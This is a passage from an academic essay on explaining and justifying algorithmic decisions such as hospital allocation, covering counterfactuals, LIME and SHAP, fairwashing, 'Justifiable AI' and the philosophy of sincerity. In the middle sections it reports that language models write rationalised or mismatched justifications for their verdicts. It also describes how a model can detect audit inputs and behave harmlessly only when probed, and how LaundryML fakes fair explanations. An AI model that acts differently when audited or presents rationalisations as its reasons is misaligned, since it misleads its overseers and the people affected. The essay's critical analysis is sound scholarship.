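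Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Counterfactuals work best for contesting. If Ana learns that eight conditions would have been enough, and she knows that the clerk left three off her record, she has grounds to contest the decision without understanding the model. For people who want to try again, they propose offering several counterfactuals instead of one, and even having companies promise to honour a counterfactual if the person meets its terms within a set time. A lender could make that promise more easily than a hospital with a fixed number of places.

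The choice of distance matters a great deal, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then asked what would have brought each student's prediction up or down to the average. One Black student's results were as follows.

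| Distance | Grade average | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student's real record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled as in the formula above | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

With unscaled distances, the student would have needed an absurdly high grade average. With the other distances, most of the required change was in the test score. In every version the student would also have had to be white, which is direct evidence that the network used race against this student. But none of the counterfactuals for white students scored by the same network changed their race. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that leaves out race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend large-scale statistics for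 finding systematic bias.

### Explanations built or chosen to mislead

An operator with something to hide can exploit this freedom. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan had she belonged to that group, or it could leave the group out and tell her that she would have got the loan with twice the income.

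An operator can also build the model itself to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that both methods test a model on altered records, and that these records often look nothing like real people. A program can learn to spot them. The team's model therefore had two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f discriminates and ψ is harmless. Real people always get f, while the explanation program mostly sees ψ.

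The team tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. On the first two datasets f used only race, and on the third only gender. The harmless part used a feature unrelated to the protected one, sometimes a column of made-up data. The researchers trained a standard classifier on real and altered records to tell them apart. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test record. Researchers are still working on defences, as *SHLIME* (2025) shows.

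This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on explanations alone, but much less so for one who looks at the decisions. Anyone who compared the outcomes of real Black and white defendants would have found the discrimination immediately, because f sorted them only by race.

Fairwashing doesn't even require changing the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the word for giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program, LaundryML, that takes an unfair model and searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate it but look fairer. It scores each list by

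(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is the share of cases where the list disagrees with the model. Unfairness is the gap between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision. When the operator raises β, the program gives more weight to looking fair and less to being accurate.

Suppose a model admits 20 of 50 white patients and 10 of 50 Black patients, a gap of 20 percentage points. A list of rules matches 90% of the model's decisions. In the other ten cases, it refuses five white patients whom the model admitted and admits five Black patients whom the model refused. Because of these ten mismatches, the list admits 15 patients from each group and shows none of the gap, even though its 90% match makes it sound like a good explanation.

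The researchers tested LaundryML on 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and 6,167 people from a Florida recidivism dataset. It found rule lists that closely imitated the unfair models but were considerably fairer, and it could do the same for a single decision. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such explanations continued to work on new cases and even on other models, which makes them hard to detect. They proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all the explanations that fit a model well. In the example, a list that is 90% accurate could show a gap anywhere from 0 to 40 points. With a range that wide, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the model's fairness from the fairness of the explanation.

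### What an honest attribution can't settle

Feature attributions have limits even when nobody is cheating. Imagine that spending is a model's only input, that the average score is 0.5 and that Ben gets 0.8. His spending gets a share of 0.3, the difference between the two scores, whatever the shape of the model between or beyond them. Ben therefore can't learn from the share whether spending another $500 would raise or lower his score.

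*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this. It covers methods whose shares add up to the full prediction and, when two models are added together, equal the sum of the shares for each model. Exact Shapley values are one such method. For any share and any behaviour near the patient, there is a model that has both. Someone who has only the share can therefore do no better than guess whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score.

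The theorem shows that such models exist, not that hospitals use them. Anyone with access to the model can also easily get around the problem by entering Ben's record with the extra $500 and checking the output. Ben usually doesn't have that access, so he gets only the share.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a proof, checked by the program Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features move together and equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Suppose that patients who cost more also file more insurance claims, so the two numbers carry nearly the same information. Training might produce a model that relies mostly on spending, or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on claims. A faithful ranking has to put spending first for one model and claims first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same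 for both. Leaving the two features tied avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

The paper also calculates how unevenly the credit can be split. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model, the ratio between the two features' shares is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that is more than five to one, though the paper adjusts the formula to fit experiments. If the hospital retrained its model every year, Ana's letter could cite her spending one year and her claims the next, even if neither her health nor the model's accuracy had changed. It would be better to report the two together and say that the data can't separate them.

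### Explanations that are "insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that people want the reasons that actually produced a prediction, and that methods like LIME and SHAP don't provide them. Canada's Bill C-27, for example, called for "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". These methods instead give people a formula from a second model that happens to agree with the first one about their case. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't think the software has intentions.

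Explanation software has been compared to a clerk. A judge refuses a man parole, and the man asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the man he was refused because he had not. But the judge may never have thought about diplomas. Everyone who got parole may also have been wearing a blue T-shirt. The clerk would not offer that as the reason, but only because the clerk knows something about how judges think, knowledge the software lacks.

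The practical harm is that people plan around the wrong thing. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that admits students with a neural network, using their grades and their scores on the LSAT admission test. An applicant with a score of 175 who relied on a line that fits the network well around 165 would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires 3.4. LIME would normally fit a new line for her, but then the school would be sending a different formula with each rejection letter, and two applicants who compared letters would find that neither formula was the rule the school used.

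The comparison with the clerk somewhat understates what LIME can do. The clerk can only look at past decisions, while LIME can change the colour of the T-shirt and test whether the decision changes. If it never does, a well-fitted formula will give T-shirt colour no weight. In that limited sense, and for records similar to the applicant's, LIME does show what the model responds to. Giving two applicants different accounts isn't insincere either, if the model really does respond differently to their records. Babic and Cohen's charge is strongest when the operator presents a local approximation as the rule, or never checks how good the approximation is.

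Defenders can also cite real faults that these methods have found. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts it hadn't seen before. LIME showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The presence of such words was an operative reason that nobody had wanted, and the accuracy figure didn't reveal it. But this kind of discovery mostly benefits developers, who can look at many explanations and then fix the model, whereas Ana gets one explanation and can't fix the model.

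Another reply is that operative reasons don't matter much. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank can justify refusing a loan by giving any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if something else drove the decision. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but blames a growing gap between them, the pilot behind will expect the wrong thing next time, and they may crash. Similarly, an applicant who plans to reapply needs the real reason to know what to expect. This is a good answer for loans and law schools, but it has less force when the decision is final and the person has nothing left to plan.

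Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to be their own explanation, though they wouldn't require them everywhere, because this can reduce accuracy. In their invented law-school data, a linear rule gets 9 of 150 applicants wrong and the neural network gets 6 wrong. Writing with Savulescu in 2026, they repeated the charge and added that post-hoc methods deliver normative reasons "at most". Even that may overstate what these methods deliver, because a share of 0.4 for spending isn't a normative reason until somebody shows that spending should count.

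### Following the state's advice

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, since a correct one is a true statement about the model. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects to them for a different reason. Defenders of counterfactuals say they give people power. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whose argument Pamuk takes most seriously, point out that people need to be able to make long-term plans, and that an opaque bureaucracy can upset those plans without warning. Knowing how to reverse a bad decision gives people back some control.

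Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that a correct counterfactual lets someone bring about a result she couldn't before. But it also gives the state power over her. She learns what to do but not why it would work, so she has to take it on authority. She also doesn't choose which of many possible changes she is told about. If officials picked the one they thought best for her, they were being paternalistic, and if a program picked the smallest change or a random one, nobody considered her interests. If she badly needs the result, she isn't free in any meaningful sense to ignore the advice.

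Pamuk's example is child protection, where agencies such as the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already use algorithms to estimate the risk to a child at home. Suppose such a system gave parents a list of changes they would have to make to keep their child, such as turning up to appointments on time, giving up drinking, or moving house. Most parents would do almost anything on the list, whether or not it made sense to them.

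Human social workers make demands like these too. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a social worker, and that a person's demands are more likely to make sense to them. People who follow a system's advice also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. Something like this could happen at Ana's hospital. If patients ran up bills to qualify, they would become the expensive patients the model was designed to identify, and its record of predictions would improve.

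Pamuk's argument doesn't show that parents would be better off without the counterfactual. The agency would have the same power to take their child, and the parents would know less about how to stop it. The argument is stronger against treating counterfactuals as sufficient than against giving them at all. It also applies more to the state than to a lender with competitors. Wachter and colleagues suggest letting people or independent auditors query the model directly. This would answer part of the objection, because Ana could try out changes that the hospital had not chosen for her.

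Ana could find out in an afternoon exactly how much spending it would take to get a place. She still couldn't find out why the hospital ranks patients by spending, or make it stop, and Pamuk thinks the power to do these things is more important. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole, because counterfactuals make a refusal look like the result of something about Ana when the rule may be at fault.

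## The view that a sound justification is enough, whatever produced the decision

Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole. Some philosophers and lawyers think officials don't also need to explain how it works. If Ana's hospital has good reasons for giving the last place to someone else, they argue, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at her score. Babic and colleagues, who think LIME and SHAP fail to deliver operative reasons, conclude that people have a claim to normative reasons instead. They think people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

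### Drugs, sports cars and appeal courts

People have taken paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues think AI systems can earn trust as drugs do, through testing and the institutions behind them. But while a trial can test whether paracetamol reduces pain, which everyone agrees is its purpose, no trial can show whether a kidney should go to the sickest patient or to the one who would live longest with it. Babic and colleagues accept this, so they ask for moral reasons as well as reliability.

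Defenders of this view also argue that understanding a system isn't enough for trust. Imagine a simple, public algorithm that manages a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who reads the algorithm will trust it less. The example also supports the opposing view, though, because patients found out about the penalty only by reading the algorithm. If the model were opaque, a driver who lost out might get a respectable argument about age or tissue match. An audit of outcomes would catch the penalty only if somebody had recorded what patients drive.

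Their other comparison is with courts. An American appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, but the appeals court reviews the written reasons and doesn't examine the judge's motives. Babic and colleagues allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as a bribe. This exception is awkward for them, since a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion. They could answer that a bribe casts doubt on things the appeals court doesn't recheck, such as which witnesses to believe. The same would then apply to an allocator if there were signs that its vendor had tuned it for profit.

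### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, the people responsible should consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients. They may also want to rule out some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences. The justification has to be a "sufficiently acceptable" defence of how the system distributes benefits and harms, but it doesn't have to follow from a single moral theory.

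Now suppose there are 100 patients. The first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. They consider the defence that a coin toss produced it, but they think tossing coins for organs would normally be wrong.

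A hospital could offer a better justification than the coin. Everyone in the top half of the list is in poor health, so the hospital could claim to put the sickest first, which Babic and colleagues treat as a reasonable starting point in a flu outbreak. Whether the claim is sound depends partly on whether "poor health" means a greater need for a kidney or a lower chance of surviving the operation. But the hospital could make this claim no matter what produced the list.

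The flu example shows that justifying a rule can require some explanation. A hospital treats the sickest patients first and then notices that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be fine if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital is worse at recognising illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out why the gap exists, although it may not need to look inside a model to do so.

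Babic and colleagues think people have the strongest claim to a justification when decisions are sensitive or goods are scarce. A firm that trades shares by algorithm needn't justify every trade. In cases between these extremes, people could apply for a justification. Requiring a justification makes the powerful give reasons that others can challenge, and it treats the person who loses out with respect. But it could also become an "opiate for the masses" that merely placates people. Babic and colleagues say justifications should generally not be automated, because data about what people believe can't settle which moral principle is right.

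### A second model that defends the first

Julian Savulescu, one of the three, takes a bolder position in work with the philosopher Anantharaman Muralidharan. They argue that justification serves every purpose for which people have wanted transparency, and they are willing to automate it. In their hypothetical system, "Justifiable AI", an opaque model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its output. A person reads the argument and decides whether to follow the recommendation.

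They give the example of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Sharing food with his community is much of what makes life worth living for Dave. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. The AI recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with facts that make palliative care right for him. If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had counted, he might reject the better treatment. A good justification would remind Susan what food means to him. The system's track record wouldn't do this, even if its makers also published its goals and tests, an approach known as design publicity.

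This is a persuasive case for justification, but it depends on Dave being able to compare the argument with his own values. Ana can't do that, because the hospital is comparing her with other patients, whose records she can't see, and an argument for giving the place to Ben is also an argument against giving it to her.

Muralidharan and Savulescu then consider the reasons people give for wanting transparency. One is that it helps people plan. But knowing that a bank's model penalises Black applicants won't help those applicants, since they can't change their race, whereas they may be able to meet a reasonable standard that a banker would accept. Another reason is that transparency lets people challenge decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu think that how a model reached a decision doesn't affect whether the decision is right, so a challenge should address the reasons for and against it. On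 trust, they say that a doctor who has followed an argument can take responsibility for acting on it.

Fairness is a harder problem for this view. Suppose a bank turns down Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and the second model's justification is that his score is below 720. That is a reasonable standard, but the bank rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660, which is also reasonable. A banker who looks at one case at a time will never notice the discrimination. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that auditors can find the inconsistency by comparing the justifications.

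The reply works if the second model's letters always cite credit scores. But they might cite Sam's credit score, another Black applicant's short work history and a third's lack of savings. The auditors might then find no contradiction between the letters and would have to compare outcomes instead.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also accept a surprising consequence of their view. Suppose the stated rule requires a score of 700 from every applicant, but the model actually requires 710 from Indian applicants. By luck, no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. They consider the bank's procedure fair because the banker applied the stated rule to everyone. If an Indian applicant scored 705, the banker should notice that the refusal didn't fit the rule and approve the loan. This relies heavily on the banker to catch the model's errors, and the doctors whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied did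 little to correct their algorithm.

### Reasons that rejected applicants can accept

For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification succeeds when the person who receives it can accept the decision as legitimate after thinking it through, even if it went against them. This idea comes partly from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that the aim of an argument is to win its audience's agreement. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas they take a classification of the ways in which people account for what they do:

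| Model | What the justification appeals to |
|---|---|
| Technical | Scientific and technical soundness |
| Norm-oriented | Laws or moral and social norms |
| Expressive | Values the recipient shares |
| Communicative | The better argument, after a real exchange |

Explanations can take the same four forms, but they have to describe what actually happened. A norm-oriented explanation must therefore report the rules that the designers followed, even though a justification of the same form may cite a rule that played no part in the design.

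Tajouri and colleagues apply this to university admissions in France. Since 2018, a national platform called Parcoursup has matched applicants for first-year places with courses. Its designers can say that the algorithm is better than the previous one and complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute either point. They believe that good students deserve a place on the course they want, and they would like to know why they didn't get one. Regional authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. A single department can get another 500 to 1,000, and universities often send standard replies.

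The problem is worse on Monmaster, the platform for master's degrees, where the rules prohibit selecting students by their grades but the director of one law programme admitted that grades decided who got in. The platform would record that a rejected applicant's level was "satisfactory" while those admitted were "excellent". One student who wanted to become a notary felt that nobody had taken into account her good record or her internships in the profession.

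Tajouri and colleagues warn that a justification may be "strategic", offering acceptable reasons in place of the true ones. A company might reject job applicants from outside a rich neighbourhood and say that it hires nearby to support the local economy. People's agreement therefore can't be a sufficient test of a justification, because they may accept a false reason more readily than the true one. Tajouri and colleagues put most hope in dialogue between universities and applicants. Such dialogue would help the future notary only if the director told her about the grades.

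Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, offer more practical advice. They say that a justification should state the values behind a system, include several points of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the person reading it. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until Austria stopped it in 2020. One sample justification gives arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm jobseekers. Another lists the ethical principles that the developers said they had followed.

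These justifications are quite different from those in Justifiable AI. Kolářová and Schmude want to know what the institution is trying to achieve, and they exclude generated text that merely rationalises a single output. They concede that a justification without an explanation can satisfy its readers while the system discriminates against them, so they want people to have both.

### An argument for every answer

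The main objection to Justifiable AI is that the second model will produce a justification for whatever the first one recommends. It can justify choosing Ben by his high costs, which home care might reduce, or choosing Ana by her five chronic conditions. Because it would have produced an argument for either patient, its argument is no evidence that the hospital chose the right one.

Existing language models give some grounds for this worry. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested models that judge the quality of summaries and found that they frequently rationalised their verdicts when researchers changed the labels attached to the texts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their moral justifications used the language of mature moral reasoning, whatever the dilemma. In some models, the justification didn't fit the action chosen. Evidence also suggests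 that the chain of thought a model writes before answering can be a rationalisation.

Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake, such as an invented fact, an invalid step or an important omission. A user who knows the subject can look for the mistake and reject the recommendation. They also cite evidence that language models hallucinate more when asked to defend falsehoods.

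This view seems right about a medical diagnosis, but their own example of Sam is a problem for it. His credit score was 680, and 720 was a reasonable threshold. The banker could find no mistake in the argument for refusing him, because the fault was in how the bank treated other people.

Defenders of this view have three replies to the worry that users will miss mistakes. First, whether an argument justifies a decision is a separate question from whether people can recognise that it does. Second, developers can make the first model more reliable, so there are fewer bad decisions to defend. Third, people are even worse at finding flaws in their own reasoning than in someone else's, so an imperfect second opinion can still help. The first reply is correct, but it won't help a hospital decide whether to buy the system. The third is plausible for Susan, who had overlooked something. How much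 it helps in general depends on how often bad arguments convince people.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also consider a choice between System A, which is right 99% of the time but gives no arguments, and System B, which is right 80% of the time and gives arguments for its answers. They say that when the two disagree, whether people should follow A, the seemingly obvious choice, depends on B's argument, which might reveal a decisive reason why A is wrong in that case.

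Some invented numbers illustrate how good the arguments would have to be. Suppose that B produces a convincing argument for 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 76 of these come with a convincing argument. Another 20 are wrong, and 12 of these come with one. The chance that an answer is right, given a convincing argument, is therefore

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 86%

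Hearing the argument raises confidence from 80% to about 86%. If B convinced people as often when it was wrong as when it was right, confidence would stay at 80%, however impressive the arguments sounded.

People learn more when the argument is unconvincing. Only 12 of the 100 answers come with an unconvincing argument, and eight of those are wrong. If all the answers were yes-or-no decisions and users reversed those 12, they would get 84 right instead of 80.

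That is a useful improvement, but far too small to justify overruling A. Suppose the systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently. A alone is right on 198 of them, and B alone on eight. When they disagree and B's argument is convincing, B still has only about a 6% chance of being right. For that chance to reach 50%, B's arguments would have to convince people in fewer than 4% of the cases where B was wrong. A decisive argument should win, as Muralidharan and Savulescu say, but people would have to be extremely good at recognising one.

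### Whether people can tell good justifications from bad ones

One experiment came close to testing Justifiable AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. For some groups, a different model then wrote an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people, who earned more if they judged the answers accurately.

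| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept right answers, but also slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. If the same rates held for a system that was right 80% of the time, about 84% of the answers people accepted would be right, compared with 82% with no argument and about 85% with arguments on both sides. These differences are small, and each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the results somewhat support Kolářová and Schmude's advice to include more than one point of view.

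People also mistook the justification for an explanation. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written the argument independently. They rated the AI's actual reasoning text helpful only 56.5% of the time. If the hospital sent Ana a well-written justification, she might well believe she had learned how it made the decision.

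Larger studies have also found that arguments can persuade people without making them more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation, and much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. Model-written arguments both for and against an answer shifted its ratings, even though people need little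 help with such questions.

The best result for justifications comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and people who saw arguments written by experts got 55.5%. Those who saw both the AI's answers and its arguments got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and also corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%. But in a similar study with visual puzzles, the AI's arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy.

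One likely reason for the difference is that the text of an LSAT question contains everything the reader needs, so people can check an argument line by line. A doctor at Ana's hospital could check some of a justification in the same way, by comparing it with Ana's medical record. The doctor would find it much harder to notice if the justification had left out something about the forty other patients who wanted the place.

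Evidence about allocation itself is scarce. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations derived from definitions of fairness. These explanations made the decisions fairer, but they were designed to draw attention to fairness rather than to defend whatever the AI had recommended.

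People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues conclude that a model's record made no difference unless people could see it.

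Ana's doctors would get much less feedback than that. They could follow her health after the refusal, and Ben's after he got home care, but they would never see how she would have done with home care.

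## The view that the stated reasons must be the ones that drove the decision

Ana's doctors may never learn whether giving the place to Ben did more good, so they can't use results to separate a sound justification from a merely persuasive one. Some people would therefore also require that the reasons the hospital gives Ana be the ones that led it to refuse her. The corrupt Chancellor fails this condition even though her tax is good. Political philosophers have a well-developed version of the idea, called the sincerity requirement, but most ask for something weaker.

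### Believing a reason and acting on it

Rawls thought citizens use political power properly only when they "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think that others could accept them. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, works out what such a duty requires of judges. A speaker is sincere if and only if she intends to say what she says and believes it. A judge must therefore publish at least one reason she believes is enough to justify her ruling, and must not present as her own any reason she thinks falls short.

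The legal philosopher Martin Golding considered it irrelevant whether the stated reasons drove the decision, because whether a ruling is justified depends on how well the judge argued for it. Schwartzman accepts that sincerity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound argument, but still sees two benefits in it. Judges can only check their reasons from their own point of view, so they are more likely to give good reasons if they give the ones they believe. Publishing those reasons also lets other people find the mistakes in them.

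The first benefit is doubtful for an allocator, since a language model might write better arguments than the ones the hospital's staff believe. The second applies well. If the hospital tells Ana that other patients were sicker when it ranked patients by spending, she will use her appeal to argue about how sick she is, and the rule about spending will go unchallenged.

Sincerity is narrower than candour. Schwartzman imagines a judge who thinks that either of two legal reasons would settle a case. He prefers the first because it would extend the law in a way he likes, but his two colleagues accept only the second, so he writes the court's opinion on the second and never mentions the first. He is sincere, and he is candid in the sense of disclosing enough to avoid knowingly misleading people, but not in the sense of disclosing everything he thinks relevant. Schwartzman requires only the first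 kind of candour and regards the second as going beyond a judge's duty.

A person can also be sincere without being candid in either sense. In an old story, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors approached and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said truthfully, and rowed on. A hospital could do the same to Ana by telling her only that demand for home care was high.

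The judge in Schwartzman's example may have cared mainly about the reason he left out. The requirement concerns what he believes would justify the ruling, not what moved him. Schwartzman's later article *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) defends a similar duty for citizens, also without requiring them to act on the reasons they offer.

The philosopher Robert Audi holds this view about support for coercive laws. Under his principle of secular motivation, people should not advocate such a law unless they have a good enough non-religious reason for it and that reason is enough to motivate them. The test is whether they would still support the law if their other reasons disappeared. Audi asks why a reason should move other people if it doesn't move the person offering it. One answer is that it may still be a good reason. People also often don't know what moved them, which makes the principle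 hard to follow.

The difference affects what Ana's letter can say. Suppose the hospital's director believes that Ben is more likely to need emergency treatment and that this justifies giving him the place. She can sincerely write, "We think Ben's higher risk justifies our decision," but she can't truthfully write, "We refused you because Ben's risk was higher," because the formula ranked patients by spending and chronic conditions, and nobody had measured the risk of an emergency. Schwartzman's requirement permits the first wording as long as it doesn't knowingly mislead Ana. This condition is a real limit because, as Palod and colleagues found, people readily take an argument supporting an AI's answer as an account of how the AI reached it.

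### Different reasons for different people

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong defends a more demanding version of sincerity. Enrico Zoffoli sets it out in Baiasu and Loriaux's collection *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017), using two citizens called Andy and Bea. Andy may support a proposal only if he reasonably believes that

1. he is justified in endorsing it,
2. Bea is justified in endorsing it, and
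3. Bea would be justified in accepting the arguments he has given her.

According to *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, Quong defends the principle by arguing that it separates justification from manipulation and treats Bea as someone who can understand and respond to moral reasons.

Quong thinks the principle rules out "convergence", the view that a law can be justified to different people by different reasons. Suppose Andy, an atheist, tells Bea that her scripture supports a welfare law. He thinks her scripture is false, so on Quong's view he can't sincerely believe that it justifies the law to her.

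Kevin Vallier and Gerald Gaus defend convergence, as does Billingham in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*. Billingham replies that people can be justified in believing things that are false. Aristotle, given what he knew, had good grounds for thinking the sun went round the earth. Similarly, someone who rejects the authority of the Torah can still see that a Jewish friend has a reason not to eat pork. A society might introduce payments for the long-term unemployed because libertarians, followers of Rawls and Christians each support them on their own grounds, and nobody is being insincere if they all say so openly.

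Billingham still requires that Andy be able to see how Bea's reason follows from her other beliefs, and that he not rely on a belief of hers that he knows to be factually mistaken. Convergence, adapted to Ana's hospital, would let the director defend the ranking to taxpayers on the grounds that it saves money and to doctors on the grounds that it prevents emergencies. But if the director knew that Ana's spending was low because the clinic was far away, she couldn't tell Ana that it showed Ana was well. Quong would be stricter and allow the director only arguments that she herself accepts.

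Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, defends citizens who argue from their own religious or philosophical views by pointing out that proposing a law is different from demanding that others obey it. A proposal leaves everyone free to reject it. The hospital can't use this defence, because it has already refused Ana. Tyndal agrees with Quong, though, that pressing an argument on someone is manipulative when you know it works only because her beliefs are badly formed. This is a greater danger for an allocator than for a politician giving a speech, because software could write every patient a different letter, fitted to her existing beliefs.

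Zoffoli would treat sincerity as desirable rather than strictly required. Sincerity concerns what people believe, and reasonable people believe many things on poor grounds. A theory that admits all these beliefs gives us no way to tell good reasons from bad ones, so it is no longer a theory of justification. This is a good objection to relying on sincerity alone, but a weaker one to combining sincerity with a separate test of whether the reasons are sound, which is roughly how Schwartzman uses it.

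### Honesty instead of sincerity

Carey, in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, would let people offer reasons they don't believe, provided they say so. Under his honesty principle, anyone who offers a reason for a proposal must publicly declare whether they believe it is a public reason that is sufficient to justify the proposal. Even intelligent people who reason carefully make mistakes, so it can be useful to offer an argument one thinks is flawed and see whether others find merit in it. This need not deceive anyone, because the audience knows what the speaker thinks.

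*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* replies that officials can be honest and still disrespect citizens. Officials can test doubtful arguments in universities or clubs, where they aren't exercising power over anyone. When they make decisions, they use power that belongs to all citizens, so they owe those citizens reasons that everyone can assess.

Carey's principle would be an easy improvement when a second model writes an allocator's justifications. The hospital would have to tell Ana whether it believed the generated argument, but not whether the argument had anything to do with her score. For that, the letter would need another line, such as "We ranked patients by last year's spending and number of conditions; a separate program wrote the argument above."

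### How American law holds decision-makers to their reasons

Courts need rules they can enforce, so they cannot leave officials' motives to conscience as philosophers can. American law has at least three such rules, each closer than the last to requiring officials to give the reason that drove the decision.

The oldest argument for this view is that it stops officials from changing their reasons later. *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) concerned managers of a utility company who had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, citing principles of fairness from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would judge the order only by the grounds the Commission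 had based it on. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience and the aims of the statute, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

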